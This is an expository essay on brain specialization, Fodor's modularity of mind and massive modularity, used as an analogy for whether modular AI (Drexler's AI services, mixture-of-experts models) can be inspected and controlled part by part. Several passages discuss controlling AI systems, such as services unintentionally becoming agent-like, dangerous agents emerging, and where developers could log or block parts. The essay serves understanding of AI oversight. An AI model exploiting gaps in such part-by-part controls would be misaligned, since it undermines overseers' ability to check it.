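# Brain specialization and the modularity of mind as an analogy for modular AI

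## The question and the background it needs

Parts of the human brain specialize. Some regions respond to sentences far more than to anything else, and damage to them can remove an ability while leaving others close to normal. Yet a healthy person usually acts as one agent with reasonably consistent goals. This combination matters for AI design because AI systems also develop specialized parts, and it is unclear whether people could inspect and control such a system part by part.

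The case of a man known as G.S. shows how sharp the specialization can be. At 48 he had a stroke in the left half of his brain. *Evidence from formal logical reasoning* (Kean, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reports that when tested at 50, he scored at or below chance on sentence comprehension. He had marked trouble with sentences like "The diver splashed the dolphin", where only the grammar shows who splashed whom. But he solved 39 of 40 puzzles in which he had to find the rule that turned one list of numbers into another, and he scored 26 out of 30 on a standard test of visual patterns, well above average for his age.

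The first question is whether specialized parts can coexist with a unified agent, meaning a system whose parts jointly select actions that serve one fairly consistent set of goals. The second is whether specialization inside a network makes its parts as separable as AI services. An AI service is a separately built and deployed system that performs a bounded task and passes its results through a defined interface, so engineers can test it, replace it or keep information from it. The case of G.S. is some evidence that specialized parts can coexist with a unified agent. It is much weaker evidence of separability, because nobody removed his language regions and ran them on their own.

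### What scans and injuries can show

Most of the specialization at issue lies in the cortex, the folded sheet of nerve cells that forms the brain's outer layer. Researchers can measure its activity indirectly in healthy people with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects the changes in blood oxygen that follow nerve cell activity. Because the whole brain is always active, researchers compare two conditions that ideally differ in a single demand and look for regions where the signal differs.

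Kean and colleagues scanned 29 healthy adults this way. They first located each person's language regions by comparing brain activity when the person read sentences and when they read strings of made-up words. Then they compared hard logic problems with easy ones. The language regions responded strongly to both hard and easy written syllogisms, as expected, since people had to read the problems, but the response to the hard ones was not detectably stronger. The regions responded slightly more when people had to find a number rule than when they applied a known one, but the effect of language was more than four times as strong.

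A scan shows that a region is active during a task, but not that the task needs it. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* (2021) reports that the language regions respond when healthy people do a nonverbal task about the meaning of events, but people with extensive damage to those regions can still do it. To find out which regions a task needs, researchers study people with lesions, which are areas of damaged tissue, and test what they can no longer do.

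Lesion evidence is also hard to interpret, because stroke damage follows blood vessels rather than the borders between functions. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* (Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues, 2015) compared 37 stroke patients who had aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain injury, with 23 who did not. One task was to arrange pictures into a story, which requires reasoning but no speech. The patients with aphasia earned about 35% of the possible points and the others about 61%. The difference remained significant after adjusting for age, education and lesion size. Baldo and colleagues take this as a sign that language supports complex reasoning.

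Kean and colleagues reply that language regions sit close to regions that do other cognitive work, so one stroke often damages both. Adjusting for lesion size does not solve this problem, because two lesions of equal size can damage different neighboring regions. A patient who has lost language but can still reason is therefore more informative than a group in which both abilities decline together. Such patients exist, but they are not the rule. *Different Cognitive Profiles of Patients with Severe Aphasia* (2017) describes earlier work on 17 people with global aphasia, a near-total loss of language. Some had almost normal cognition otherwise, while others had severe impairments in every area. Kean and colleagues had only two patients, G.S. and S.A. S.A.'s brain damage came from an infection, and he solved 19 of 25 rules. These cases are enough to show that an adult can reason logically with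 very little grammar. They do not show whether language helps most people reason, or whether children need it to learn how.

### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists put particular weight on double dissociations, in which damage to one part of the brain impairs task 1 but spares task 2, and damage to another part does the reverse. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* (2023) gives the textbook example of speech. Lesions in Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe, impair speaking, while lesions in Wernicke's area, further back, impair understanding speech. The invented scores below show the pattern.

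| | Sentence task (% correct) | Rule task (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy adult | 95 | 92 |
| Patient A, lesion in one region | 30 | 90 |
| Patient B, lesion in another region | 93 | 35 |

Patient B is needed to rule out the explanation that both tasks draw on one shared resource. With patient A alone, the sentence task might simply need more of that resource, so moderate damage would ruin sentences first. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* (2023) gives a short proof that uses both patients. Let *p* be the amount of the resource a patient has left, and assume that neither score can fall when *p* rises. Patient A does worse than patient B on sentences, so A must have less *p*. But A does better than B on rules, so A must also have more *p*. Both cannot be true, so no single resource of this kind explains the table.

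G.S. and S.A. are examples of patient A's row only, but the skeptic's explanation still fits them badly. A healthy adult understands a short sentence about a dolphin effortlessly but has to work at the number rules, so a general loss of mental power should have impaired their use of the rules first. *A right frontal network for analogical and deductive reasoning* (Mole, Ruffle and colleagues, 2025) links reasoning to the right frontal lobe, so patients with damage there are a natural place to look for the reverse case in patient B's row.

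The proof rules out one shared quantity, but it does not establish that the brain contains two separate components. *Systemic neuropsychology* (2026) cites older work in which double dissociations appeared in distributed systems, such as simulated neural networks, that had no separable components in any strong sense. A dissociation also does not imply that the systems involved work in isolation. Kean and colleagues stress that the language regions constantly exchange information with the systems for knowledge and reasoning, which is necessary for people to say what they think.

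### AI services instead of one agent

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, is the best-known statement of the hope of checking an AI system part by part. Drexler proposed "comprehensive AI services" as an alternative to the single powerful agent, pursuing goals of its own, that much of the earlier writing had pictured. In his proposal, general capability comes from a large and growing collection of systems, each doing a bounded task, and one of the services is developing new services. Like "general" in "artificial general intelligence", "comprehensive" refers to the range of tasks covered. The collection as a whole can do anything a general agent could, although no single system has to.

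Drexler's favorite example is translation. In a 2018 talk also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, he described a translator as a function that takes in one string of characters and outputs another. Such a system might translate better if it knew a great deal of history, chemistry and psychology, but its job would still end with the text, and it would have no plans for the wider world. The scheme also includes agents as products, such as a self-driving car, which has narrow goals.

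Services are attractive for safety because they have boundaries. Developers can test a stable, single-purpose product before release, and they can set independently built systems to check each other's work. These boundaries come from how the systems are built. Drexler wrote that structure arises when developers compose components, and he warned against starting from a unitary system and asking how to divide it. His warning applies directly to the comparison with brains, because looking for services inside a brain means dividing a system that grew as a whole and was not assembled from tested components.

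Drexler acknowledged that the scheme does not guarantee safety. The 2019 report finds no sharp line between safe services and unsafe agents, and raises the possibility that linked services could start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it. In 2023 he clarified that he meant the services picture to add to existing concern about agents, not to replace it, and that he expected dangerous agents could still emerge, perhaps with relative ease. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* (2026) maintains this position. It describes intelligence as a resource that people can organize into bounded tasks, but accepts that the classic worries are often correct for systems that persistently pursue unbounded goals.

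### From separate services to parts of one model

Developers now train one large general model, often called a foundation model, and adapt it cheaply to many uses, an approach the report had not discussed. Barnett (2023), in *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, read the services picture as one in which developers train a new model from scratch for each task, which becomes very wasteful once training is expensive. In his hypothetical example, automation spreads slowly if automating each task costs $1 trillion. If a general model instead costs $999 billion and each adaptation costs $1 billion, automating nearly everything becomes affordable soon after the first success. He adds that sharing a base model affects safety, because products built on it may all inherit its flaws. A translator and a coding assistant that look like separate services may then fail in the same way. Drexler acknowledged in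 2023 that he had envisioned specialized systems, and that a single language model now translates, summarizes and writes code.

If one model does all these jobs, the boundaries that made services attractive have to come from inside the model or from controls around it. Whether they can come from inside depends on how such models work. An artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. Neurons form layers, and each layer passes its outputs to the next. During training, a program adjusts the weights in many small steps to reduce the network's errors. For a language model, the error is usually how badly it predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Nobody assigns jobs to individual neurons, so any specialization among them develops through training.

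One common design, the mixture of experts, does have visible internal parts. Some of its layers contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and a learned router that chooses a few of them for each token. As *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) describes it, the router gives every expert a score, turns the scores into weights that sum to one and keeps the experts with the highest weights, for example 8 out of 128. Each chosen expert processes the token, and the layer multiplies each output by its router weight and adds the results. Some designs also include shared experts that run on every token.

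The design saves a lot of computation. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, an open model from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights but uses only 104 billion (under 4%) at a time. According to ByteByteGo's *How Open-Weight Models Changed the AI Landscape* (2026), every major open frontier model released in 2025 and 2026 is a mixture of experts.

This revived the hope of separable parts. If a model contains experts, perhaps a developer could keep the ones for mathematics, delete the rest and test what remains as a separate service. Wang and colleagues tried something similar, keeping only the quarter of experts most relevant to a subject. A standard mixture of experts then lost about 10 percentage points on subject tests. Its experts had specialized in things like prepositions and punctuation, which every subject needs. A model trained specifically to group its experts by topic lost about 1 point. The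 name "expert" therefore guarantees very little about whether a part can be separated by subject, which depends heavily on how the model was trained.

Ablation means removing parts of a network to see what it can no longer do. Researchers set the activity of chosen neurons or experts to zero, or replace it with an average value, and run the tests again. This is the closest counterpart to lesion evidence and in some ways much better, because the researcher picks the exact site, can undo the damage and can repeat the experiment on an identical copy. As in studies of stroke patients, a failure after losing a part shows that the part contributed something, but the part may still be useless on its own.

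### The several meanings of "module"

Writers on all these subjects use the word "module" in different senses. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes several within the study of the mind. For the philosopher Jerry Fodor, a module is above all a mechanism that works on a narrow range of inputs and has little access to information elsewhere in the mind. In work that draws on the linguist Noam Chomsky, a module can be an inborn body of knowledge about one domain, such as language. Evolutionary psychologists call a mechanism a module if natural selection shaped it for a particular function, even if it exchanges information freely with other mechanisms. Software engineers use the word for a component with a defined interface that they can swap out.

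A finding can support one of these senses without bearing on the others. The evidence from G.S. supports functional specialization, because his language regions contributed much more to understanding sentences than to finding rules. It does not show that those regions lacked access to the rest of what he knew, or that they were already organized for language at birth. It also gives no reason to think they could have been swapped out.

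## Fodor's encapsulated modules and the central system

Engineers can limit an AI service to the information it needs for its task. The closest idea in the study of the mind is informational encapsulation, which Jerry Fodor put at the center of his account of modules. An encapsulated system can use only its inputs and the information it stores itself, even if the person knows other things that would help.

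In *The Modularity of Mind*, Fodor (1983) set out to rehabilitate faculty psychology, the old view that the mind contains many fundamentally different mechanisms and that behavior results from several of them acting together. He argued that the mechanisms for perception and language are modules, but those for thinking are not.

Fodor (1985), in *Precis of The Modularity of Mind*, explained encapsulation with the example of a blink. If an old friend jabs a finger toward your eye, you blink even though you know he would never hurt you, because the reflex has no access to what you know about him. A chess move, by contrast, depends on what the player believes about the position and the opponent, and on whether the player wants to win.

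Fodor placed perception between the two. Like thought, it requires inference, because the light that reaches the eye does not fully determine what is out there. Inferences need premises, so perception must draw on some stored knowledge. Fodor pointed out that this knowledge need not include everything the person knows, although many psychologists had concluded that it did. He described a module as a special-purpose computer with its own database. A module for understanding English would have access only to the sound of the sentence and a grammar of English.

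### The nine marks of a module

Fodor listed nine features that modules tend to have. The table groups them as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) does.

| Group | Mark | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Flow of information | Informational encapsulation | Little gets in: the system uses only its inputs and its own store |
| | Limited central access | Little gets out: the person cannot observe the steps before the result |
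| Manner of working | Mandatory operation | The system runs whenever the right stimulus appears |
| | Speed | It finishes in about half a second or less |
| | Shallow output | It delivers simple categories such as "dog", not theoretical ones such as "proton" |
| Subject matter | Domain specificity | It answers a narrow range of questions, for example about faces |
| Brain | Fixed neural architecture | It runs on particular circuits |
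| | Characteristic breakdowns | Damage causes a specific deficit, such as an inability to recognize faces |
| Development | Characteristic pace and sequence | It matures on a schedule, as when children say single words at about 12 months and use complex grammar at about 24 |

Fodor counted a system as modular if it had most of the nine marks to an appreciable degree, so modularity in his sense has no sharp boundary. Encapsulation matters most, partly because it helps to explain several of the others.

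A system with no access to a person's wishes will run whether or not the person wants it to, which is why English speakers cannot hear English as noise. A system with little information to search can also finish quickly. People who repeat speech while they listen to it typically lag by about a quarter of a second, roughly the length of a syllable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an experiment in which people matched pictures to descriptions with 96% accuracy when each picture appeared for 167 milliseconds. Shallow outputs fit the same explanation, since classifying something as a dog takes less computation than reaching a conclusion that depends on a scientific theory.

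Encapsulation's link to the brain is weaker. Fodor thought that restricted information flow often goes together with distinct neural structure, but not that it must. Encapsulation has no obvious bearing on when a system matures.

### An illusion that knowledge does not remove

The standard evidence for encapsulation is the Müller-Lyer illusion, which consists of two lines of equal length with a pair of short fins at each end. On one line the fins spread outward, and on the other they fold back over the line. The line with the outward fins looks longer, and the lines look just as unequal after a viewer has measured them and found that they are equal.

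The person now has the correct belief, but the process that produces the visual impression does not use it. Wanting the illusion to go away does not help either. Fodor concluded from this that at least some perceptual processes are insensitive to at least some beliefs and desires. He also thought the arrangement made good biological sense, because "prejudiced and wishful seeing makes for dead animals."

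Experience over many years may still affect the illusion. In 1966 Segall, Campbell and Herskovits reported that Western adults were more susceptible to it than adults elsewhere, and that hunter-gatherers from the Kalahari Desert were nearly immune. Children were more susceptible than adults in the same culture. McCauley and Henrich think these results suggest that a person's surroundings help to shape the visual system. But they acknowledge that the results don't show that a belief can change how the lines look while a person is viewing them. A system can learn from a wide range of experience as it develops and still be unable to use most of what the person knows when it runs.

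### What encapsulation is not

Encapsulation is easy to confuse with domain specificity. As the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains, domain specificity limits which inputs a system can process, while encapsulation limits what other information it can use while processing them. A system that responded only to faces, but identified them using everything you know about who is in town this week, would be domain specific but not encapsulated. A system that accepted questions on any subject, but looked up all its answers in one small fixed list, would be encapsulated but not domain specific.

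Cognitive impenetrability is a weaker property than encapsulation. A system is cognitively impenetrable if the person's beliefs and desires cannot directly influence how it works. Every encapsulated system is impenetrable, because beliefs and desires are among the information it cannot use. But a system can be impenetrable without being encapsulated. For example, hearing would be if it used information from vision but was unaffected by the person's beliefs and desires.

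Inaccessibility restricts the flow of information out of the system. When people listen to a sentence, they become aware of its meaning but not of the many steps that produced it. Encapsulation would help someone check an AI system part by part, since a part cannot act on information it cannot access, but inaccessibility would make checking harder because the checker would see only the part's final output.

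### Why central systems are not modules

Fodor contrasted modules with central systems, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)* describes as responsible for forming beliefs and making decisions. His argument that they are not modular runs roughly as follows:

1. Central systems settle what a person believes.
2. Settling what to believe is an isotropic and Quinean process.
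3. No encapsulated system can carry out a process of that kind.
4. So no encapsulated system can settle what a person believes.
5. Modules are encapsulated.
6. So central systems are not modules.

"Isotropic" means that anything a person knows could be relevant to any question. Fodor's example was that botany might constrain astronomy, if someone could find the connection. The same is true of ordinary questions. If a woman notices that her neighbor's curtains have been closed for three days and wonders whether he is ill, the answer might depend on the dates of the school holidays, or on something he once said about a cousin in Lisbon. Nobody could list in advance all the facts that a module for questions about neighbors would need in its database.

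"Quinean", after the philosopher W. V. Quine, means that the support for a belief depends on properties of the whole belief system. The woman could account for the curtains equally well by supposing that her neighbor is a spy, but that explanation is worse because she would have to revise many of her other beliefs. She can only judge this by considering how the idea fits with those beliefs. A system that had access only to the facts about curtains could not make this comparison.

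Fodor's argument depends mostly on the claim that belief formation has these two properties, and he supported that claim mainly by analogy with science. Scientists draw on distant fields and prefer theories that are simple and fit with what they already accept. Fodor regarded scientific discovery as ordinary thinking on a larger scale.

Fodor was pessimistic about research on central systems. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wrote that successful science needs simple subsystems that researchers can isolate and that behave in isolation much as they do within the whole system. He thought modules met this condition and central systems did not. An internal part of an AI system would have to meet nearly the same condition before anyone could test it as a separate service. Fodor also expected central thought to have no distinctive location in the brain. However,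 the multiple-demand network, a set of regions that become more active as many kinds of task get harder, is now a candidate for a central system with a fairly definite location.

### Three ways to block the argument

Some critics deny that central processes are global, meaning isotropic and Quinean. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *So how does the mind work*, a reply to one of Fodor's later books, objects that Fodor equates the inferences of a single mind with what the scientific community has achieved over millennia. The psychologist John Morton wrote in *Too little and too latent* (1985) that he could not credit his own belief system with the integrity that Fodor saw in his own.

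Both objections weaken the analogy with science more than they weaken the conclusion. The argument requires only that central processes be fairly global, which is hard to deny, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A person may never connect two contradictory beliefs, and most people will never relate botany to astronomy. But they could make these connections if someone pointed them out, which a strictly encapsulated system could not do.

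One could also accept that central processes are global but claim that an encapsulated system could still carry them out. This is the least attractive option, because a process that may need any of a person's beliefs seems by definition to require wide access to them.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers weakens the remaining premise, that modules must be encapsulated. He allows a module to use some outside information as long as it cannot use all of it. Central systems could then be modules, but not in Fodor's sense, so his conclusion about modules as he defined them would stand. The weaker notion is also less useful for explaining why brain damage can remove one ability and spare others.

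### Does belief change what people see?

If Fodor was wrong about perception, then even his best examples of modules are not encapsulated. Fodor set three conditions for a convincing counterexample. The information must come from outside the module's own database. It must change perception itself, not just the judgment people make afterwards. And it must affect the system that normally does the perceiving, since people may fall back on general problem-solving when a signal is very poor.

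In the McGurk effect, people watch a video of someone saying "ga" while the soundtrack plays "ba", and they hear "da". Fodor's account can accommodate this if speech perception is a single module that takes input from both the eyes and the ears, although the effect looks at first like a counterexample because what people see changes what they hear.

Some other effects are harder to explain this way. When people see one flash accompanied by two beeps, they often report two flashes. In the rubber hand illusion, an experimenter brushes a person's hidden hand and a visible rubber hand at the same time, and the person comes to feel that the rubber hand is theirs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no plausible specialized system that would cover all the senses involved in such cases. These cases count against strict encapsulation, but they do not show that beliefs influence perception,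 because the influence comes from another sense.

Sentence context comes closer to belief. In a 1970 experiment, Warren replaced the first "s" in "legislatures" with a cough, and listeners filled in the missing sound. A defender of Fodor can say that the language module contains a list of English words and only one of them fits. But listeners also fill the gap with a "wh" sound in "the *eel is on the axle" and with a "p" in "the *eel is on the orange". Several words fit "*eel", so listeners have to use the rest of the sentence to choose one.

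Fodor replied that such effects show context changing which answer people are inclined to give, but not what they perceive. David Caplan of McGill University, in a commentary printed with Fodor's summary, asked where else context could have an effect. At most, context can make a word more likely, so the listener accepts it on less evidence from the sound.

Caplan offered another explanation of why perception looks encapsulated. Very little of what people know helps them work out the grammar of a sentence, so a system with access to all of it would still use almost none of it and would look just like an encapsulated system. Similarly, if a test finds that part of a neural network does not use some piece of information, that part may have no access to the information, or the information may not have been useful in that test.

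The largest body of apparent counterexamples concerns vision. According to Discover's *Cognition and perception are separate after all*, researchers have claimed that a heavy backpack makes a hill look steeper and that sadness makes things look darker. Others have reported that desirable objects look closer. By the early 2010s, some authors considered the matter settled. In *Précis of "Cognition does not affect perception"*, Firestone (2019) quotes Vetter and Newen, who wrote in 2014 that belief in encapsulated visual processes "cannot be justified anymore".

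Firestone and Scholl, however, concluded in *Cognition does not affect perception* (2016) that none of the hundreds of studies gave compelling evidence that beliefs or desires directly change what people see, and that a handful of recurring mistakes could explain the results. One mistake is to treat a judgment as a perception. In a 2004 study by Witt, Proffitt and Epstein, people who had thrown a heavy ball at a target gave larger estimates of its distance than people who had thrown a light one. The target may have looked farther away to those who threw the heavy ball, or they may have judged it to be farther away because it was harder to hit. When Woods, Philbeck and Danoff later told people to report only how far away the target looked, the effect of effort disappeared.

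Attention explains other results. Golfers' estimates of a hole's size vary with how well they are playing, but objects also tend to look larger and closer when people attend to them. Firestone and Scholl accept that people can choose what to attend to, but they argue that this changes what the visual system receives, much as turning one's head does, without giving the system access to beliefs.

Another challenge comes from predictive processing, a theory in which higher levels of the brain constantly predict the activity of lower ones, and the lower levels send back only the errors. The philosopher Andy Clark argued in 2013 that this makes the line between perception and cognition "fuzzy, perhaps even vanishing". Zoe Drayson replied in 2017 that each level may depend on the one directly above it without depending on every level above that.

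Fodor guessed in 1985 that the experiments needed to settle these questions would take about twenty years, but the dispute continues four decades later. Strict encapsulation looks doubtful, given the evidence on sentence context and on effects between the senses. Much better supported is the narrower claim that most of what people believe and want has little direct effect on what they see.

### Modules at the edges of one agent

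In Fodor's account, perceptual systems work fast but use little information, and slower central systems with access to far more information correct and combine their outputs. For example, a carpenter who knows the Müller-Lyer illusion still sees one line as longer, but if she has to cut a board to match it, she relies on the measurement. Planning happens in the central systems, so if Fodor was broadly right, a mind with perceptual modules is still a unified agent.

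The case of G.S. fits Fodor's account fairly well. Fodor counted language among the modular systems, so he would expect that a person could lose much of it and still reason.

Fodor's argument gives a reason to expect some part of the mind to draw on everything a person knows. It does not explain why that part's goals would be coherent, because access to information does not by itself make goals consistent. Someone can know everything about their own smoking and still want both to quit and to have another cigarette.

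An AI system with the same layout would fit poorly with Drexler's proposal, in which no single service has to do the central job. Developers might be able to isolate and thoroughly test its speech recognizer, but they would learn very little about the whole system's goals. The part that formed its plans would need the widest access to information, so it would be the hardest to bound.

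## The massive modularity debate

Fodor concluded that the systems that form beliefs and make plans are not modules. In the 1990s several researchers argued that modules do the reasoning and planning too. Their view, called massive modularity, matters for the comparison with AI services because it describes a mind that does everything a unified agent does without any central system. But its defenders needed a looser definition of "module" than Fodor's, and a looser definition implies less about whether anyone could separate the parts.

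### Modules for reasoning and planning

The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby, who helped to found evolutionary psychology, described the mind as a "confederation of hundreds or thousands of functionally dedicated computers" (quoted in Villena, 2023, *Massive Modularity*). In their view, each computer evolved to solve a problem that hunter-gatherers faced repeatedly. The many modules they proposed include ones for using tools and caring for children.

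Their best-known proposal is a module for detecting cheaters. The evidence comes from a puzzle in which people see some cards and a rule of the form "if p then q", and must say which cards they need to turn over to check whether any break the rule. Barrett and Kurzban, in *Modularity in Cognition* (2006), describe a version with the rule "If you have worked for 15 years then you receive a pension". People who imagined themselves as workers tended to look for employers who had withheld earned pensions, while those who imagined themselves as employers tended to look for workers with unearned pensions. The rule was the same in both cases, so a device that applied logic regardless of subject should have picked the same cards.

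This shows that content affects reasoning, but the evidence for a separate mechanism is weaker. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who reason poorly about social exchange also have other social impairments.

The anthropologist Dan Sperber went further than Cosmides and Tooby. In a 1994 paper he proposed that the mind is modular "through and through", with some modules as small as a single concept. Sperber's *In Defense of Massive Modularity* recalls that even Tooby gently warned him against going too far.

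A planning module cannot have all nine of Fodor's marks of modularity. For example, it has to work with beliefs as well as sights and sounds. The table shows which of these marks each theorist kept.

| | What a module has to be | What it no longer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmides and Tooby | Specialized for a recurring ancestral problem, with content suited to it | Encapsulation, speed, shallow output |
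| Sperber | A distinct mechanism that draws on a limited store of information | A narrow subject matter |
| Barrett and Kurzban | Functionally specialized, with definite requirements for its inputs | Encapsulation, mandatory operation or any other fixed list of marks |
| Carruthers, in his 2006 book | Able to break down separately, with internal steps that other systems cannot access | The other marks, including encapsulation in Fodor's sense |

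Barrett and Kurzban point out that a system can have wide access to information and still process it in a specialized way, as an internet search engine does. They also think encapsulation is always relative to a type of information. For example, people are reluctant to eat fudge shaped like feces even though they know it is fudge. The system that produces disgust apparently cannot use that knowledge, though it may well use other knowledge.

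### Narrow and wide encapsulation

Carruthers calls his looser standard wide-scope encapsulation. Under it, a module can use some outside information but not all of it. Fodor's stricter standard is narrow-scope encapsulation, and every system that meets it also meets the looser one.

Villena interprets the wide sense to mean that a system can search any information the person has, but follows rules that stop the search early, so most of what the person knows has no effect on any given occasion. Suppose a module judges whether a stranger is trustworthy. With narrow encapsulation, it might use only the stranger's face and some stored rules about faces, whereas with wide encapsulation it could consult any memory but would stop after the first five that seemed relevant.

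The difference matters to anyone who wants to treat an internal part as a service. Narrow encapsulation lets a developer name information that can never affect the part's output, but a stopping rule does not, because any fact could be one of the five.

### The argument from design

Carruthers's first argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection builds biological systems in small steps.
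2. A complex system built in this way has to consist of parts that work, and can change, separately.
3. The human mind is a complex biological system.
4. So the human mind is probably massively modular.

The second premise is based on the idea that selection could hardly improve one part if every change to it disrupted the others. The philosophers James Woodward and Fiona Cowie reply that many traits cannot change separately. For example, the number of lungs an animal has depends on the same developmental processes that make its left and right sides match. There also seem to be limits on how far one brain area can grow without others growing too.

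In *The Mind is not (just) a System of Modules*, Woodward and Cowie also reject the assumption that each function has its own mechanism. Feathers first evolved to regulate temperature and later served for flight and mating displays. Similarly, the processes that identify objects may produce information that helps people judge depth, which also relies on several other mechanisms.

In *Moderately Massive Modularity*, Carruthers accepts much of this. He expects evolution to have made "kludgy" modules by linking and reusing older systems. But the second premise depends on selection being able to change one module without affecting another, which is harder the more parts the modules share.

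The conclusion also falls short of Carruthers's own definition of a module, which requires that other systems have no access to the module's internal steps. He argued that if another system had access, any change to the module would require a change in that system too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a monitor might work the same way whatever the details of the process it monitors. If so, the parts of an AI system could be separately modifiable and still open to inspection.

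### The argument from adaptive problems

Cosmides and Tooby argued from the problems that our ancestors had to solve:

1. When two problems need different solutions, one general solution works less well than two specialized ones.
2. Our ancestors faced a huge range of problems, many of which no single mechanism could solve.
3. So the human mind probably contains many specialized mechanisms.

They summed this up by saying that a jack of all trades is "necessarily a master of none". Woodward and Cowie think the first premise is false as a general rule. Whether selection favors specialists depends on how stable the environment is and how harmful each kind of mistake is. Woodward and Cowie cite evidence that the climate and social life of early humans changed a lot, which would have favored the ability to learn new things quickly.

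Even if specialization was useful, it can be explained without modules. Samuels (1998), in *Evolutionary Psychology and the Massive Modularity Hypothesis*, argues that the evolutionary arguments give no reason to prefer modules to what he calls the library model. In that model, general-purpose processes use all of the mind's specialized bodies of knowledge, much as one reader can use manuals on plumbing and on first aid. Specialized performance alone therefore cannot establish that the mind has specialized mechanisms.

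Language models give another reason to doubt the first premise, since one general model now does many tasks that used to need separate systems. But they do not support the library model in particular, because a general model may develop specialized parts during training.

### The argument from tractability

A computation is tractable if a system can finish it with the time, memory and energy it has. Tractability matters because some obvious ways of reasoning are hopelessly slow. Imagine checking 100 beliefs for consistency by going through every combination of true and false. There are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and at a billion per second the check would take around 40 trillion years. The argument is:

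1. Mental processes are computations.
2. They must be tractable, because people do complete them.
3. Only encapsulated systems can carry out tractable computations.
4. So the mind consists wholly or largely of encapsulated systems, which are modules.

The philosopher Richard Samuels (2005), in *The complexity of cognition*, attacked the third premise by distinguishing the information a system can access from the information it does access. Tractability requires only that the system not go through everything it can access. A person in a large library can take any book off the shelves and still finish an essay by reading six of them.

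Carruthers could reply that a system with good stopping rules is encapsulated in the wide sense. That saves the third premise but makes the conclusion much weaker, because a single general-purpose reasoner with good stopping rules would also be encapsulated in this sense. The final step fails too, since a system can be encapsulated in the wide sense without being a module.

Even if modules make thinking tractable, we still need to explain how the mind came to have a workable set of them. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, argue that massive modularity moves the problem of intractability to evolution rather than solving it.

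### How information reaches the right module

A mind made entirely of specialized modules needs some way to route each piece of information to the right module. Fodor called this the input problem and illustrated it with a mind that has one module for triangles and another for squares. Some mechanism has to tell the shapes apart before sending them on, so it must accept both, which makes it less specialized than either module. If that mechanism is itself one of several specialized modules, another mechanism has to route information among them, and so on.

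The anthropologist Clark Barrett answered with an analogy from chemistry. Enzymes are molecules, mostly proteins, that speed up chemical reactions in cells. Each binds only to molecules that fit its shape, so a cell can mix thousands of substances without a sorter. He proposed in *Enzymatic computation and cognitive modularity* (2005) that mental modules work similarly. They share a common pool of information, and each has a template for the items it can process. A module puts its results back in the pool, where other modules may use them, and it can attach tags that change how those modules treat an item. Barrett and Kurzban add the simpler example of eyes and ears. Both are exposed to light and sound, but nothing has to direct the light to the eyes.

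Suppose someone notices that Ana took two loaves from a stall and left money for one. With a central dispatcher, the steps might be:

1. The dispatcher receives a description of the event and classifies it as social exchange.
2. It sends the description to the exchange module, which returns "Ana cheated".
3. The dispatcher sends this result to a module for understanding other minds, along with the fact that Ana was talking to her son at the time.
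4. That module returns "Ana may have miscounted".

The dispatcher has to recognize examples of every domain, so this mind is not modular throughout. With matching, the steps would be:

1. The description goes into a pool that every module can read.
2. It fits the exchange module's template, roughly "someone took a benefit without meeting the condition", so that module runs and adds "Ana cheated" to the pool.
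3. This result and the fact about her son fit the template of the module for other minds, which adds "Ana may have miscounted".
4. A module for avoiding snakes has access to the same pool but finds no match and does nothing.

Matching removes the dispatcher but creates other problems. If there are 1,000 modules, each new item needs up to 1,000 comparisons, although the modules could make them all at once. The pool also now contains two conclusions about Ana, and nothing in the scheme so far determines which one will guide action. Finally, the first description had to be in the right form. The person saw a hand, some bread and a few coins, and representing that as taking a benefit without meeting a condition requires knowledge of prices and customs. Some of the dispatcher's work may therefore have moved to whatever prepares the descriptions.

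Sperber suggests that modules compete for limited processing resources, and that the most salient information tends to determine which ones run. In his example, he wakes to see a wet street and would normally infer that it has rained, but not if he remembers that the street is washed on the first of each month and that today is the first. Sperber thinks the memory of the street washing can become salient without any higher system deciding to retrieve it, because the wet street and the date are both already active. He admits that this is a line of investigation and not yet a worked-out theory.

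*Why the Enzyme Model of Modularity Fails to Explain Higher Cognitive Processes* (2014) accepts that a common pool lets modules communicate. But it argues that modules would also have to respond to the meaning of information, not just its form, and that template matching does not achieve this.

The two arrangements would also give developers different kinds of control over an AI system. A dispatcher would let them log or block what each part receives in one place, though a mistake there would affect everything that follows. With a common pool, they would have to restrict each part's access separately. The router in a mixture of experts combines features of both. It scores every expert for each token, much as matching does, but selects the experts in one central step.

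### How modules combine what they produce

The integration problem is how to explain people's ability to think about several subjects at once. Getting information to the right module does not explain it. Planning a dinner can involve thinking about numbers, food and a feud between two guests, and whatever combines these thoughts seems to need access to several domains.

Carruthers answers that language combines the outputs of different modules. Most theorists, including Fodor, already counted language as a module, and it must take content from many other systems because people can talk about almost anything. In Carruthers's example, one module represents the shape of a room and produces "The object is in the corner with the long wall to the left". Another represents the properties of objects and produces "The object is in the corner near the red wall". The language module can use grammar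 to merge these into one sentence that describes the corner by both features. The person can then say the sentence silently. Because the language module also handles comprehension, it can process this inner speech and pass the content back to the other modules for further processing.

Carruthers calls his view "moderately" massive modularity because he grants that conscious thought can range over any subject. He also concedes that people can make new suppositions that no module produced, such as that someone has moved an object. He thinks small additions to the system might explain this ability.

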